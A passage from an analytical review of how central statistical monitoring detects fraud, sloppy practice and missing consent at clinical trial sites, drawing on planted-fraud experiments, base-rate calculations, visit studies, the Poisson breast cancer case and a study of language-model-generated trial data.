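Researchers can make up for the shortage of known fraud cases by planting false data, and they know exactly which records are false. The results depend on who fabricates the data, because a doctor who has treated similar patients may invent more convincing records than a computer.

Cragg and colleagues tabulate two exercises in which physicians helped with the fabrication. In one of them, O'Kelly (2004), three of the 22 sites had fabricated data. The statistical method caught one of the three and also flagged one honest site.

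Knepper and colleagues (2016) ran a larger exercise on a trial in chronic lung disease with 178 sites and 1,554 patients. Expert clinicians invented data for 43 patients at seven sites. The researchers then split the data to imitate trials of different sizes, and a team of clinicians, statisticians and monitors turned the test results into a rule for flagging sites.

| Imitated trial | Sites flagged | Fabricated sites caught | Honest sites flagged | Share of flags that were right |
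|---|---|---|---|---|
| 178 sites, first version | 45 | 6 of 7 | 39 | 13% |
| 178 sites, second version | 28 | 5 of 7 | 23 | 18% |
| About 60 sites, first version | 19 | 5 of 7 | 14 | 26% |
| About 60 sites, second version | 11 | 3 of 7 | 8 | 27% |

The rule caught most of the fabricated sites in three of the four versions, a good result given that each site contained only about six invented patients. But in the first version, a sponsor would have had to examine a quarter of all sites to find six of the seven fabricated ones. The share of correct flags is higher in the smaller trials partly because the same seven sites make up a larger fraction of the total.

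Kirkwood and Hackshaw's results are harder to quantify. Their programs caught some of the invented patients planted in one trial and missed others. They also tested the programs on an ongoing trial and on one whose data staff had already checked. As expected, the programs found few errors in the checked data. Cragg and colleagues include the full 2013 paper in their review but list no hit rate or false alarm rate for it.

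The planted cases suggest that site 2013 was easy to detect. It had hundreds of patients and thousands of visits, and its investigator kept up the deception for years. In the planted cases, the fake data typically involved a handful of patients, and the methods missed between one seventh and two thirds of the sites that contained it.

### Limits of the test cases

Unlike planted fraud, real fraud is known to statisticians only if something exposed it. In the stroke trial, inconsistent forms raised suspicion, and the team's own statistical analysis in 1992 found the low variation and missing adverse events that the software found again in 2020. The reanalysis therefore shows that software can automatically find what an alert statistician could find in data already under suspicion. If another site in the trial had invented its data more skillfully, the database would list it as honest, and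 missing it would not lower a method's hit rate. Hit rates on known fraud are probably too high, and nobody can calculate by how much.

The number of false alarms is also uncertain, because some of the flagged sites presumed honest may be undiscovered frauds. Cragg and colleagues point out that site visits, the usual way of establishing whether a flagged site has a problem, can miss one.

The known cases also cover a narrow range of behavior. *Research misconduct and data fraud in clinical trials* (George, 2015) lists, among prominent frauds, the case of a doctor who falsified eligibility data in multicenter breast cancer trials. Changing one entry in an otherwise genuine record leaves far fewer traces than inventing years of blood pressure readings, so good results on site 2013 are weak evidence that the method can detect such changes.

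Lindblad and colleagues tested statistical monitoring against the findings of regulators' inspections instead of proven fraud. According to Cragg and colleagues, it identified 13 of the 15 sites where inspectors had found problems, including five of the six with serious ones. This is encouraging because the sites and problems were real, but inspectors had visited only 21 of the 413 sites, so the number of false alarms among the rest is unknown.

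When fraud is rare, almost any method is usually right to pass a site. Cragg and colleagues therefore take too much comfort from the fact that five of the six methods with a usable figure were right at least 90% of the time when they passed a site. In O'Kelly's exercise, 18 of the 20 sites that the method passed were honest, or 90%, but the method missed two of the three fakes. Passing all 22 sites without looking at the data would have been right for 19 of them, or 86%.

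Another reason for caution about the reanalysis of the stroke trial is commercial interest, since CluePoints staff helped write it. The paper concludes without much qualification that the approach "is effective at detecting centers with fraud", but it also reports that an innocent site ranked highest and that the analysis failed to flag site 2013 at 20% of its data. Cragg and colleagues, who reviewed the field before that paper appeared, concluded that no method had yet classified sites reliably enough to be more widely used for choosing which ones to monitor. The reanalysis does little to change that conclusion, because it applies a better-known method without adding a new fraudulent site.

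### How common fraud is

The share of flags that are false alarms also depends on how many sites commit fraud, and the evidence on that is poor. George attributes this to researchers defining misconduct differently, the difficulty of identifying the population they are sampling, and the strong incentive for guilty people to lie. Guesses have ranged from the view that known cases are the "tip of the iceberg" to a claim that 99.9999% of scientific reports are truthful.

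The best-known figures on research fraud come from a meta-analysis by Fanelli, which pooled surveys published between 1987 and 2008. About 2.0% of scientists admitted that they had fabricated or falsified data (95% confidence interval 0.9 to 4.5%), and 14.1% knew of a colleague who had (9.9 to 19.7%). The first figure is probably too low, since some people won't admit fraud even anonymously. The second isn't a rate of fraud, because several colleagues may know of the same case. Both figures cover researchers in many fields over a long period, whereas a sponsor needs to know the share of sites in one trial that fabricate or falsify data.

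Statisticians who work on medical studies report more fraud. Ranstam, Buyse and colleagues (2000), in *Fraud in Medical Research*, surveyed 442 members of an international society of biostatisticians. Of the 163 who replied, 81 knew of at least one fraudulent project close to them in the previous ten years. People who knew of fraud may have been more likely to reply, but even if none of the others knew of any, that would be 18% of those surveyed. This is compatible with a low rate of fraud per site, because a statistician may work on dozens of projects in ten years, each with many sites.

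Results from direct examination of data vary even more. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* cites a 2021 audit in which editors of the journal *Anaesthesia* examined patient-level data from 153 submitted trials. They judged that 44% contained false data and 26% contained fabricated data. The same review cites an analysis of 5,087 published trials in which a strict statistical test of the treatment groups' baseline data flagged about 1.6% of the unretracted trials. The audit and the analysis used different evidence and standards. Both assessed whole trials, many of which may have had no outside sponsor supervising them.

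Confirmed cases suggest that fraud rates in supervised trials are low, with large exceptions. The stroke trial had one known fraudulent site out of 60, HOPE had none, and POISE had nine out of 109. POISE and the stroke trial are famous in this literature because they contained fraud, so they are weak evidence about ordinary trials. De Viron and colleagues consider overt fraud rare in their experience. In *Fraud in Clinical Trials*, George, Buyse and Piantadosi (2022) agree that the few reported cases suggest a very low rate, but stress that reliable evidence is still lacking.

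### What share of flags would be fraud

A sponsor can still calculate what a flag is worth at different rates. Let π be the share of sites that commit fraud, *s* the sensitivity and *c* the specificity. The share of flags that point to fraud is

$$\frac{s\,\pi}{s\,\pi+(1-c)(1-\pi)}$$

Suppose a method flags 80% of fraudulent sites and 10% of honest ones, which is slightly better overall than the rule in the lung disease exercise. In a trial with 200 sites, one of them fraudulent, it would flag about 20 honest sites and have an 80% chance of flagging the fraudulent one, so about 4% of flagged sites would be fraudulent. If ten of the 200 sites were fraudulent, it would flag about eight of them and about 19 honest ones, so about 30% of flagged sites would be fraudulent.

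| Sensitivity 80%, with specificity of | 1 fraudulent site in 200 | 1 in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4% | 30% |
| 99% | 29% | 81% |

The second row uses roughly the specificity that one of the POISE scores achieved in HOPE. Reducing false alarms from 10% to 1% of honest sites helps far more than better detection could. With a specificity of 90% and one fraudulent site in 200, even a method that caught every fraud would raise the share of flags that were correct only from 4% to 5%. A sponsor that tightens the threshold will usually lose some sensitivity, so the actual gain is smaller than the table shows.

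The moxifloxacin study by Kuzman and colleagues gives a rough comparison from a method used while data were still coming in. Its organizers telephoned 14 sites and excluded four. The other ten gave plausible explanations. If all four excluded sites invented data, 29% of the telephoned sites committed fraud. The true share could be as low as zero, or higher than 29% if some of the ten explanations were false.

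Only fraud counts as a success in these percentages. A flag that leads to a miscalibrated instrument or an untrained nurse is also useful, and de Viron and colleagues report that such problems are quite common. But a sponsor that treats flagged sites as suspects will mostly accuse honest people. In the example, a flag raises the odds of fraud eightfold, from 1:199 to about 1:25. Further tests on the same database add less evidence than their p-values suggest, because they often pick up the same unusual patients or habits. The blood samples from site 2013 were stronger evidence because they did not depend on what the investigator wrote on the forms.

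## What happens after a site is flagged

A flag identifies a site with unusual data, and someone then has to find out why. Sometimes reading the test results is enough. Otherwise the sponsor questions the site, retrains its staff, sends investigators or, in the worst case, discards its data.

### From opening a signal to closing it

De Viron and colleagues (2024) describe the follow-up procedure in the CluePoints software. When a site crosses the threshold on a particular test, the system creates a record called a risk signal. Members of the study team read the result and close the signal at once if they decide that the result does not reflect a real problem. Otherwise they open the signal, and someone investigates or tries to correct the problem. The signal stays open until the team considers it resolved or can do nothing more, for example because the site has closed.

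The reviewer needs the individual test results because the overall score doesn't show what to ask about. If a high score comes from blank fields, the reviewer should ask the site about data entry. If the pattern suggests that the site's patients are older or sicker, the team can check this in the database before contacting anyone.

At one site in a dermatology trial, the score had reached 1.45 and the team investigated two signals. The first was a very high treatment response rate, caused by a data entry error that the site corrected. The second was a low volume of the trial drug dispensed to patients. A monitor checked how staff weighed the drug and whether their scale was accurate, but the cause was that staff had misunderstood what to report. When the team closed the signals, neither result was still significant and the score had fallen to 0.75.

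A site in a gastroenterology trial had an initial overall score of 1.6, and the software created 19 signals for it. The team closed 15 of them without investigation, because the site's patients were unusually ill and some of the trial's assessments did not apply in its country. The other four concerned missing data and adverse events that the site should have reported. When the team followed up, the site supplied the missing data and reported more adverse events. But its score rose to 3.31, probably because its patients were still unusually ill and the additional data made this difference more statistically significant. The site had both innocent peculiarities and real faults, so the team would have missed the faults if it had assumed that the peculiarities explained all 19 signals.

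Follow-up on key risk indicators works the same way. In their 2022 study of these indicators, de Viron and colleagues describe a site that took 32 days on average to enter the data from a visit, compared with 5 days across the trial. A monitor discussed the delay with the staff, and the average fell to 4 days. The team kept the signal open for several months to make sure the improvement lasted.

At another site, in an oncology trial, staff had reported no adverse events in 16 patient visits, when the trial's average predicted about 13. After retraining, the site's total rose to 12 events in 19 visits, and some of these had begun before the software flagged the site. The late reports are good evidence that the site had failed to report events, because chance could explain a rise in new events but not the addition of old ones.

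These procedures suit problems that a site is willing to fix. If the sponsor suspects fraud, asking the site why its blood pressures hardly vary could show a fabricator what to change. The sponsor therefore has a reason to open a for-cause audit before revealing which tests flagged the site. Audits can also fail to prove fraud, and in the stroke trial the proof came from blood samples.

Excluding a site's data is the last resort. In a randomized trial, removing a whole site takes patients out of every treatment group, so the comparison at the remaining sites is still fair. This holds only if the decision to exclude the site does not depend on how well the treatment seemed to work there. A sponsor that dropped sites where its drug did badly would make the drug look better than it is. People who don't know which patients received the drug should make the decision, and the sponsor should report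 the results with and without the site.

### Whether scores improve after follow-up

In the 2024 study, de Viron and colleagues tried to measure whether follow-up improves the data. They took completed trials that had used the CluePoints software between September 2015 and February 2023 and selected every site with a score above 1.3 and at least one signal that the trial team had investigated. This gave 1,111 sites in 159 trials, run by 23 organizations. They compared each site's score when the trial team opened the first signal with its score when the team closed the last one. Some sites went through this more than once, so there were 1,264 comparisons.

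The score fell at 1,044 of the sites (83%) and ended below 1.3 at 64%. The median score fell from 1.74 to 1.00. The researchers also ran the software on two older trials that had not used central monitoring. In those trials, 43 sites had a score above 1.3 at some point, and 24 of them (56%) had a lower score by the end.

Some flagged sites improve even if nobody intervenes, because of regression to the mean. A site's result is partly a real difference and partly chance, and a site is more likely to cross the threshold when chance has pushed its result up. Chance is unlikely to push the later data as far in the same direction, so the result tends to move back toward the average.

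The effect can be large. Suppose that an honest site's average on one variable is two standard errors above the rest purely by chance, and that the site then enrolls as many patients again. If the new patients alone are *z* standard errors above the rest, the result for all the patients together is

$$\frac{2+z}{\sqrt{2}}$$

This is less than 2 whenever *z* is below 0.83, which happens 80% of the time, so four out of five such sites would improve even if the sponsor did nothing. If the difference is real and as large as it first appeared, *z* averages 2 instead of 0, and the result is less than 2 only 12% of the time. Flagged sites are a mixture of both kinds, so the share that would improve without follow-up could be almost anywhere between 12% and 80%.

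De Viron and colleagues assume that, without regression to the mean, half of the scores would fall by chance. But real differences become more statistically significant as data accumulate, so 50% is not a natural baseline. The evidence for follow-up therefore depends on whether the two older trials are a fair comparison.

They differ from the monitored trials in at least four ways, all of which would widen the gap even if follow-up had no effect:

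- The monitored group includes only sites where the team chose to investigate a signal. The older trials include every site above 1.3, even those with unusually old or sick patients, whose scores would stay high whatever anyone did.
- In the monitored trials, the team decided when to close a signal, and a normal-looking result is a good reason to close it. In the older trials, the researchers always used the score at the end of the trial.
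- Monitored trials typically had an analysis every month, so they had more chances to catch a site at a temporary peak. The researchers analyzed the older trials at only four points.
- The researchers reconstructed the earlier stages of the older trials from the final databases, in which data managers had already corrected ordinary errors. Later corrections could therefore not lower the scores, as they could in the monitored trials.

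Two trials are also a small sample. Scores fell at 21 of 35 sites in one trial but at only three of eight in the other. The second trial was neurological, with 60 sites and 7,000 patients, so it is probably the stroke trial. If so, the eight sites included site 2013, whose score rose as its invented data accumulated.

De Viron and colleagues caution that the comparison was not randomized and rests on limited evidence. They still regard the gap as a sign that monitoring works, because the confidence intervals (80 to 85% and 41 to 70%) do not overlap. The intervals make chance an unlikely explanation, but they don't account for the differences in how the researchers selected and timed the comparisons.

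The score measures how unusual the data are, not how accurate, so even in a fair comparison a falling score would not prove that the data had improved. Someone who invents patients can lower the score by inventing more varied ones. New, sound records can also lower it by diluting false ones that remain in the database. At the gastroenterology site, the score rose while the data improved.

The researchers reply that once an investigation has confirmed a fault, the unusual pattern is evidence of that fault, and correcting it should make the site's data more like those at other sites. This is reasonable for confirmed faults, but the 83% covers all investigated sites, whether or not the team confirmed a fault. They also suggest that the true rate of improvement is higher than 83%, since some sites were unusual for innocent reasons and others had no patients left in the trial. These reasons explain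 why some scores stayed high, but they don't show that follow-up lowered the others.

The 2022 study had no comparison group. Of 2,027 signals on key risk indicators, at 1,676 sites in 212 trials, 83% improved. Indicators based only on a site's latest entries improved most often, with delays in data entry improving 92% of the time. De Viron and colleagues explain that cumulative indicators understate improvement because they still include the old data. But indicators based on recent entries are also more affected by regression to the mean, because new data completely replace the old. With such an indicator, 98% of the honest sites in the example above would improve without any follow-up.

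Of the 73 sites flagged for their adverse event rate, 58 moved closer to the trial's average, although in most cases the monitors could not confirm that anything had been wrong. The researchers attribute the change to staff becoming more attentive after discussing the flag. That may be true, but regression to the mean would also bring the rates closer to the average.

### Visits to flagged and unflagged sites

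A sponsor can test its flags more directly by visiting both flagged and unflagged sites. Knott, Valdes-Marquez and colleagues (2015), in *Improving efficiency of on-site monitoring in multicentre clinical trials by targeting visits*, did this in a large international trial. A senior monitor made comprehensive visits to 21 sites over twelve months. Central statistical monitoring had given 12 of them high scores. The other nine had low scores, but the trial's teams in the same countries thought they might have problems.

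Eleven of the 12 flagged sites had findings, compared with two of the nine others. If the flags were unrelated to the findings, a gap this large would occur by chance about twice in a thousand such comparisons. Most of the sites that worried the country teams turned out to be in order.

However, the study covers few sites in a single trial. The published abstract doesn't precisely define "sloppy practice", its term for the minor findings, or state whether the monitor knew which sites had high scores. A monitor who knew may have searched those sites more thoroughly.

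A larger study, TEMPER, used a stricter design to test triggers, the fixed limits that prompt a visit. The study, reported in *Triggered or routine site monitoring visits for randomised controlled trials* (Stenning, Cragg and colleagues, 2018), covered three cancer trials. Each had more than 100 sites and between 10 and 17 triggers, such as too many missing forms, slow answers to queries or general concern among the staff. Whenever a trial's team chose a site to visit because of its triggers, a computer proposed a matching site with few triggers, a similar number of patients and a similar time in the trial. Monitors visited both, usually within four weeks of each other, and completed 42 pairs of visits between 2013 and 2016. A committee that did not know which sites had been triggered reviewed all the important findings.

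| Study | Type of finding | Flagged sites | Comparison sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knott and colleagues | Any | 11 of 12 (92%) | 2 of 9 (22%) |
| | Sloppy practice | 10 of 12 (83%) | 2 of 9 (22%) |
| | Serious | 1 of 12 (8%) | 0 of 9 |
| TEMPER | New major or critical | 88% | 81% |
| | The same, without re-consent | 86% | 60% |
| | The same, without any consent findings | 69% | 45% |
| | New critical | 36% | 19% |

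The main measure was the share of sites with a previously unknown major or critical problem. It was only 7 points higher at triggered sites than at untriggered ones, with a confidence interval from −8 to 23 points. But the study had little chance of detecting a difference on this measure. Stenning and colleagues had expected problems at 40% of the untriggered sites and designed the study to detect a gap of 30 points. Since 81% of the untriggered sites had a problem, the gap could not have exceeded 19 points even if every triggered site had one.

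Most of the findings concerned consent forms, especially re-consent, in which patients sign a new form after the information about the trial changes. The changes were typically minor updates on side effects. Before the first analysis, the committee had recommended a second one that excluded these findings, and it showed a gap of 26 points (8 to 44). This is fairly good evidence that the triggers helped, although Stenning and colleagues rightly give priority to the main result and conclude that the triggers did not distinguish well enough between sites. The gap in critical findings also suggests that the triggers helped, but it could be due to chance.

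Of the individual triggers, only slow answers to queries, protocol breaches and general concern had even a modest association with problems. High recruitment and missing forms, which sponsors often use as triggers, had no clear value.

TEMPER did not test central statistical monitoring, so its disappointing main result doesn't contradict Knott and colleagues' result. But it shows how much a flag's apparent value depends on what counts as a problem. Visits to flagged sites found a problem 88% of the time, a high rate but not much above the 81% for visits to other sites.

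### Randomized trials of lighter monitoring

Two other studies tested how much on-site monitoring a trial needs. *Risk-adapted monitoring is not inferior to extensive on-site monitoring* (Brosteanu, Schwarz and colleagues, 2017) reports the ADAMON study, which randomly assigned 213 sites in 11 academic trials to one of two strategies. Under the extensive strategy, monitors verified all the data of every patient. Under the lighter one, they checked only key data for a sample of patients, but visited sites with noticeable problems more often and added for-cause visits if central monitoring found irregularities.

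Auditors who did not know a site's strategy then examined 1,618 patients at 156 sites. They found major violations in 64% of patients at the extensively monitored sites and in 59% at the others. After adjustment for differences between trials and sites, the two strategies performed almost equally. At best, the extensive strategy could have reduced the share of patients with violations by about 8 percentage points, even though its monitors spent 2.7 times as long at the sites.

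The visits did lead to some repairs. For example, about 69% of the consent problems that monitors found were gone by the time of the audit. But later patients at a site did not consistently have fewer violations than earlier ones, so there was no sign that the visits prevented new mistakes. This is some reason to doubt that retraining explains most of the fall in scores in the CluePoints studies, but a limited one, because ADAMON's visits were mostly routine and the response to monitors' findings was weak in some of its trials.

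The French study OPTIMON also randomized its monitoring. According to Veeva's registry entry, *Optimisation of monitoring for clinical research studies*, the plan was to enroll 1,800 patients and compare the drug industry's usual practice with a strategy adapted to the patients' risk. Like ADAMON, it was designed to test whether the lighter strategy was at least nearly as good.

*Monitoring strategies for clinical intervention studies* (Klatte, Pauli-Magnus and colleagues, 2021), a Cochrane review of prospective comparisons of monitoring strategies, describes targeted and mainly central monitoring as promising but the evidence as limited in quantity and quality. It found with moderate certainty that risk-based monitoring is no worse than extensive visits at preventing major and critical findings. All its other results have low or very low certainty. ADAMON and OPTIMON support making fewer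 visits, but neither compared flagged sites with unflagged ones, so they provide no evidence that statistics can be used to choose which sites to visit.

### Where inspectors should go

When the concern is sloppy practice, a statistical flag is a good reason to visit a site sooner. In the trial that Knott and colleagues studied, visits to flagged sites found problems about four times as often as visits to other sites. The inspector can also use the tests behind the flag to decide what to check, such as how staff collect data or report adverse events. Stenning and colleagues did not routinely use their triggers this way, and they suggest that their visits would have benefited from it.

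The absence of a flag is a weak reason to skip a site. In TEMPER, 45% of the unflagged sites had a major or critical problem, even without counting consent forms. A sponsor that moves most of its visits to flagged sites should still visit a few others at random, so that it can find some of the missed problems and measure how much better the flags are than chance.

The visit studies offer almost no guidance on fraud, since neither reports a case of fabricated data. In the study by Knott and colleagues, the one flagged site with serious findings was underperforming. None of the nine comparison sites had serious findings, but nine visits are too few to be reassuring. Even if a quarter of such sites had serious problems, nine visits would find none about 8% of the time.

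Cragg and colleagues suspect that researchers focus too much on fraud, because miscalibrated equipment and poorly trained staff are more common and statistics can help find them too. An inspector at a flagged site should therefore expect an ordinary fault, but check whether it explains all of the unusual results. Late data entry, for instance, doesn't explain blood pressures that never vary. A visit that finds nothing wrong doesn't rule out fraud, because invented readings can also match the patient's chart.

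## What comparison between sites cannot see

Comparing sites can reveal a fault only if the fault changes the recorded data enough to stand out and most other sites don't share it. Even then, the comparison doesn't identify the cause. Trials and experiments have demonstrated some of these limits, while others follow from how the tests work but have no documented case.

| Blind spot | Evidence | Check that covers it |
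|---|---|---|
| Fault shared by many sites | Weaker results demonstrated in one trial; complete failure theoretical | Limits set in advance, calibration at every site |
| Collusion between sites | Theoretical | Comparing contractors, searching for copies across sites |
| Few patients at a site | Demonstrated with planted faults | Visits and chart audits |
| One or two altered fields | Demonstrated with planted faults; audits found real cases | Comparing original documents |
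| Patients copied from real records | Copying documented; failure of the tests theoretical | Laboratory samples, identity checks |
| Data generated by language models | Demonstrated for whole imaginary trials, not for one site among honest ones | Physical evidence from patients |
| Missing consent | Demonstrated by an audit | Reading the consent forms |
| Intent | Demonstrated in one investigation | For-cause audit |

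### Faults that many sites share

In the trial with the miscalibrated equipment, each affected site differed only weakly from the rest because so many sites had the same fault. If a fault spreads to most of the sites, the comparison starts to flag the sites that don't have it.

In the earlier example, each site has 50 patients and honest sites' observed averages have a variance of 1.08. If the protocol is ambiguous and 60 of 100 sites misread it in a way that adds 3 to every measurement, the overall average rises by 1.8. The faulty sites then lie 1.2 above it and the correct sites 1.8 below it. The misreading also raises the estimated variance of the site averages to 1.08 + 0.6 × 0.4 × 3² = 3.24, which moves the mixed-effects model's cutoff from 2.04 to 3.53. The model then flags about 5% of the correct sites and 1% of the faulty ones. On average, a sponsor would investigate two sites that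 read the protocol correctly and fewer than one that misread it. If all 100 sites misread it in the same way, the model would produce only its usual false alarms.

The psychiatric trial with the biased rating scores comes closest to a real example. Sites generally tended to give lower scores before randomization, so comparing them would have shown only which sites did it more than usual.

Detecting a shared fault requires a standard from outside the group of sites. Limits set in advance and figures from earlier trials cost little, but they reveal only large departures on the measures someone chose. Checking instruments against a reference device is more sensitive. But because comparing sites doesn't single any out for checking, the sponsor has to check them all, and loses the savings central monitoring was supposed to bring. For a rating scale, the sponsor can use a second rater who doesn't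 know the entry limit, which doubles the assessment time for every patient checked.

A contractor can introduce the same fault at many sites without any of them knowing. For example, one firm may train the nurses at 30 hospitals to record blood pressure incorrectly. Venet and colleagues point out that statisticians can compare units other than sites if the structure of the trial warrants it. A sponsor that records which firm did which work can compare the firms. This takes only one more database field, but a trial usually has too few contractors for a sensitive test.

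Collusion between sites could have the same effect. Twenty of 100 equally large sites, or two of ten, would have to submit the same kind of false data to reach the 20% of the data at which the data inconsistency score may fail. Twenty independent investigators are unlikely to agree to do that, but a firm that employs the staff at all 20 sites could arrange it with one instruction.

Colluding sites that copy each other's records are easier to find if the sponsor looks for duplicates across the whole trial instead of within each site. A trial with 2,000 patients has about two million pairs of patients, but a chance match on all eight laboratory values from the earlier example would occur in only about one in 13,000 such trials. The search therefore requires little more than computer time.

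### Small sites and early data

Suppose a site has 15 patients, and its investigator invents blood pressures whose standard deviation is a quarter below normal. A variance test at the 5% level has about a 24% chance of detecting this, even if the statistician knows the normal standard deviation exactly. With 150 patients, the chance would be above 99%.

Missing events are also hard to detect at such a site. If 10% of patients have a serious adverse event, an honest site with 15 patients reports none 21% of the time. Allowing for ordinary differences between sites (ρ = 0.02) raises this to 25%. A site that conceals every event therefore reports the same count as a quarter of honest sites of its size.

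Small sites can still stand out if their data are odd in many ways, as site C, with only 15 patients, did in the stroke trial. But less extensive faults go undetected. Kirkwood and Hackshaw's program, for example, missed sites when the number of invented patients was too small.

All sites are small at the start of a trial, when monitoring could do the most good because the sponsor still has time to correct problems. Early data are also messier. Venet and colleagues note that sites open at different times, so their patients have reached different visits, and that the database still contains typing mistakes and wrong units. These errors add noise that can hide a real fault. The sponsor could wait until data managers have removed them, but would then lose the early warning.

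A chart audit doesn't have this problem, because an auditor can read all 15 patients' charts without comparing them with anyone else's. But *Assessing the potential for prevention or earlier detection of on-site monitoring findings* describes the travel and staff time for regular visits as considerable. The travel costs about the same whether a site has 15 patients or 150, so small sites are the most expensive to visit per patient.

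### One or two altered fields

Roger Poisson, a surgeon at St. Luc Hospital in Montreal, enrolled women in trials run by the National Surgical Adjuvant Breast and Bowel Project (NSABP), a cancer research group. According to NIH's *Final Findings of Scientific Misconduct* (1993), he fabricated or falsified laboratory tests and dates of procedures in 115 instances between 1977 and 1990. *The Cancer Letter* reports that these affected 99 patients and that all but one concerned eligibility. Poisson usually changed the date of a biopsy or operation so that a woman could enroll after the deadline. He did not tamper with her records once she was in the trial.

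One of the trials, B-06, compared removal of the whole breast with lumpectomy, which removes only the tumor and a little tissue around it. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Lumpectomy Effectiveness Reaffirmed by 3 Studies*, about half a dozen of the trial's more than 2,100 cases were false. Other hospitals enrolled 1,809 of the patients, so St. Luc enrolled about 300 or more, and at most about 2% of those had falsified entries.

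A comparison of averages could hardly have detected so few changes. If each change moved a date by ten days, as in the first case the NSABP discovered, six changes among 300 patients would shift the hospital's average interval between surgery and enrollment by 0.2 days. If the interval has a standard deviation of ten days between patients, the standard error of that average is 0.58 days. Even a test that made no allowance for honest differences between hospitals would flag St. Luc about 6% of the time, compared with 5% if Poisson had changed nothing.

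A test for dates that pile up just before the deadline would be more sensitive, but not sensitive enough. If 30 of 300 patients would normally enroll in the last few days, the six false dates would raise the count to 36, but chance alone often produces counts from 20 to 40.

The Japanese stomach cancer trial is stronger evidence than the Poisson case that central statistical monitoring can miss small changes to data. In the Japanese trial, none of the software's rules could detect planted changes to a single categorical variable. The Poisson case does not show that central statistical monitoring failed, because the NSABP relied on audits, but it does show that real investigators make such small changes and can keep making them for 13 years.

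An assistant in Pittsburgh finally noticed the problem in June 1990, when she found two copies of one patient's medical report that differed only in the date of surgery, which was 19 June 1987 in one and 29 June in the other. Auditors reviewed 120 cases at St. Luc in January 1991 and found alterations in five more. They also found two versions of a laboratory report, one labeled "vrai" (true) and the other "faux" (false).

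Earlier audits had checked only eight charts per hospital, regardless of its size. St. Luc enrolled about 1,500 patients under Poisson, so eight random charts would have included at least one of the 99 falsified cases about 42% of the time. An audit would have needed about 45 charts to raise that chance to 95%. Even these figures assume the auditor saw the true version of each record, but Poisson had kept both a true and a false version.

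CancerNetwork's *HHS disciplines data manager scientific misconduct NSABP trials* reports another, even smaller NSABP case, in which a data manager falsified or fabricated data on seven follow-up reports for three patients. The group discovered this through its quality assurance audits in 1996. A comparison between sites is unlikely to detect seven false reports if each is plausible. To find them, people have to compare the reports with the original documents, and the cost rises with every chart they read. Simpler entry criteria, which Buyse and colleagues recommend, would at least reduce the temptation to falsify eligibility.

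### Patients copied from real records

When an investigator copies the records of real patients from outside the trial, as in the cases that Venet and colleagues mention, the data already have natural spread and correlations. A search for duplicates will find a patient copied from within the trial, but not one copied from the hospital's other files.

Copied patients never received the trial's treatments, so their data should show no treatment effect. But the missing effect is hard to detect at a single site. Suppose a treatment improves the outcome by half a standard deviation, and a site has 25 copied patients in each of two groups. The difference between the groups has a standard error of 0.28 standard deviations. Even if the statistician knows the treatment's true effect, the chance of noticing its absence is only about 42%. If the true effect is a fifth of a standard deviation, the chance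 falls to 11%. The test also requires knowing which treatment each patient was assigned, and the people who monitor a blinded trial usually shouldn't know this.

Laboratory samples are a better check, as site 2013's blood samples showed in the stroke trial. An investigator can copy a cholesterol value from an old file, but the old patient's blood won't contain the trial drug. Collecting, transporting and analyzing samples costs money, and patients have to give extra blood. Sampling is also slow, since the review of site 2013's samples came a year after the statistical assessment.

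A sponsor can also arrange for someone to confirm that the patients exist and took part. The main drawback is the loss of privacy. Sponsors normally receive a code in place of each patient's name, so an independent party has to hold the names and have permission to contact the patients.

Sometimes participants deceive an honest site. *Detecting and Preventing Fraudulent Participation in Qualitative Research* describes impostors in two multisite American studies that gave each participant a $50 gift card. Staff in Boston became suspicious because many people who responded to online advertisements gave internet telephone numbers and spoke in notably similar ways. Impostors would have more difficulty in a drug trial that examines patients in person. But a trial conducted mostly by telephone or online would face a similar risk, and would have to pay for identity checks that may also discourage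 genuine volunteers.

### Data generated by language models

Kuzman and colleagues write that it is "surprisingly hard" to fabricate data without leaving statistical clues. The experiment in Iran supports this for data fabricated by hand, but more recent experiments have tested whether it also holds for data fabricated with software.

In *Exploring Detection Methods for Synthetic Medical Datasets Created With a Large Language Model* (2025), Taloni, Coco and their colleagues asked GPT-4o to produce data for three imaginary trials of eye treatments. They generated 12 data sets in November 2024, ran 304 forensic checks on them and found 103 signs of fabrication, or about one for every three checks. The signs included names that did not match patients' sex, first visits on weekends, wrong ages and repetitive patterns in last digits. Correlations between variables were too weak, at below 0.1,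 whereas the Iranian volunteers had mostly made them too strong.

The researchers then gave a customized version of the model detailed instructions for avoiding such flaws, and it produced 12 more data sets. Only 14 of the 304 checks found signs of fabrication, and four of the data sets passed as authentic. The other eight still had problems, such as suspiciously shaped distributions. If every check were a statistical test at the 5% level, about 15 would fail by chance even on genuine data, so the total number of failures no longer distinguishes real data from invented data.

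The claim that plausible data are very hard to invent is therefore too strong when the fabricator has suitable software. However, the experiment does not show that a fabricated site would escape central statistical monitoring. Each data set was a complete imaginary trial, so the examiners had no honest sites to compare it with. A fabricator at one site in a real trial would have to match the rounding habits, missing values and severity of illness at other sites without seeing their data. They would also have to keep the false data consistent for months as new visits fell due.

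In other ways, the fabricator's task is easier than the one in the experiment. Most sites have real patients whose records a fabricator can imitate, and adding a few false patients to many real ones changes the site's overall pattern only slightly. Language models have also improved since November 2024. Researchers could measure the risk by repeating the study of Desmet and colleagues with a language model's data in place of the volunteers', preferably among real sites.

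Until then, nobody can give a detection rate for this kind of fraud. Hujoel and Hujoel write that the sensitivity of any such method is hard to quantify because nobody knows how people usually manipulate trial data. They simulated fraud by deleting the patients who had responded worst to a treatment and replacing them with copies of the one who had responded best, an obvious duplication that a careful fabricator would avoid.

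As fabricated data becomes more convincing, physical evidence becomes more valuable, because a language model can generate a laboratory value but not the blood sample behind it. If an independent laboratory analyzes the samples and sends the results directly to the sponsor, the site cannot alter them. But the site still draws the blood, so someone may also need to confirm whose blood it is.

### Missing consent and other gaps in the record

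A patient's blood pressure readings can be accurate even if the patient never agreed to take part in the trial. Stenning and colleagues therefore classed a monitoring finding as critical if it could seriously affect patients' rights or safety, even if the data were sound. Venet and colleagues cite a division of labor in which trial committees look for errors in design and interpretation, site visits are used to find errors in procedure, and statistics are used to find errors in data. Missing consent is an error in procedure, so under this division site visits are the way to look for it.

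An audit of the B-06 trial shows that accurate data can coexist with poor handling of consent. After Poisson's falsifications became public, the US National Cancer Institute, which had sponsored the trial, audited 37 other sites. *The National Cancer Institute Audit* (Christian, 1995) reports that the auditors examined 7,770 data points on treatment and outcomes for 1,554 patients. They verified 97.5% of the data points, and only 0.9% disagreed with the trial's file. But they found written consent dated before surgery for only 1,098 patients, or 71%. Another 210 patients had signed after surgery, 137 forms had no date, and the auditors could not establish the consent status of the other 109 patients.

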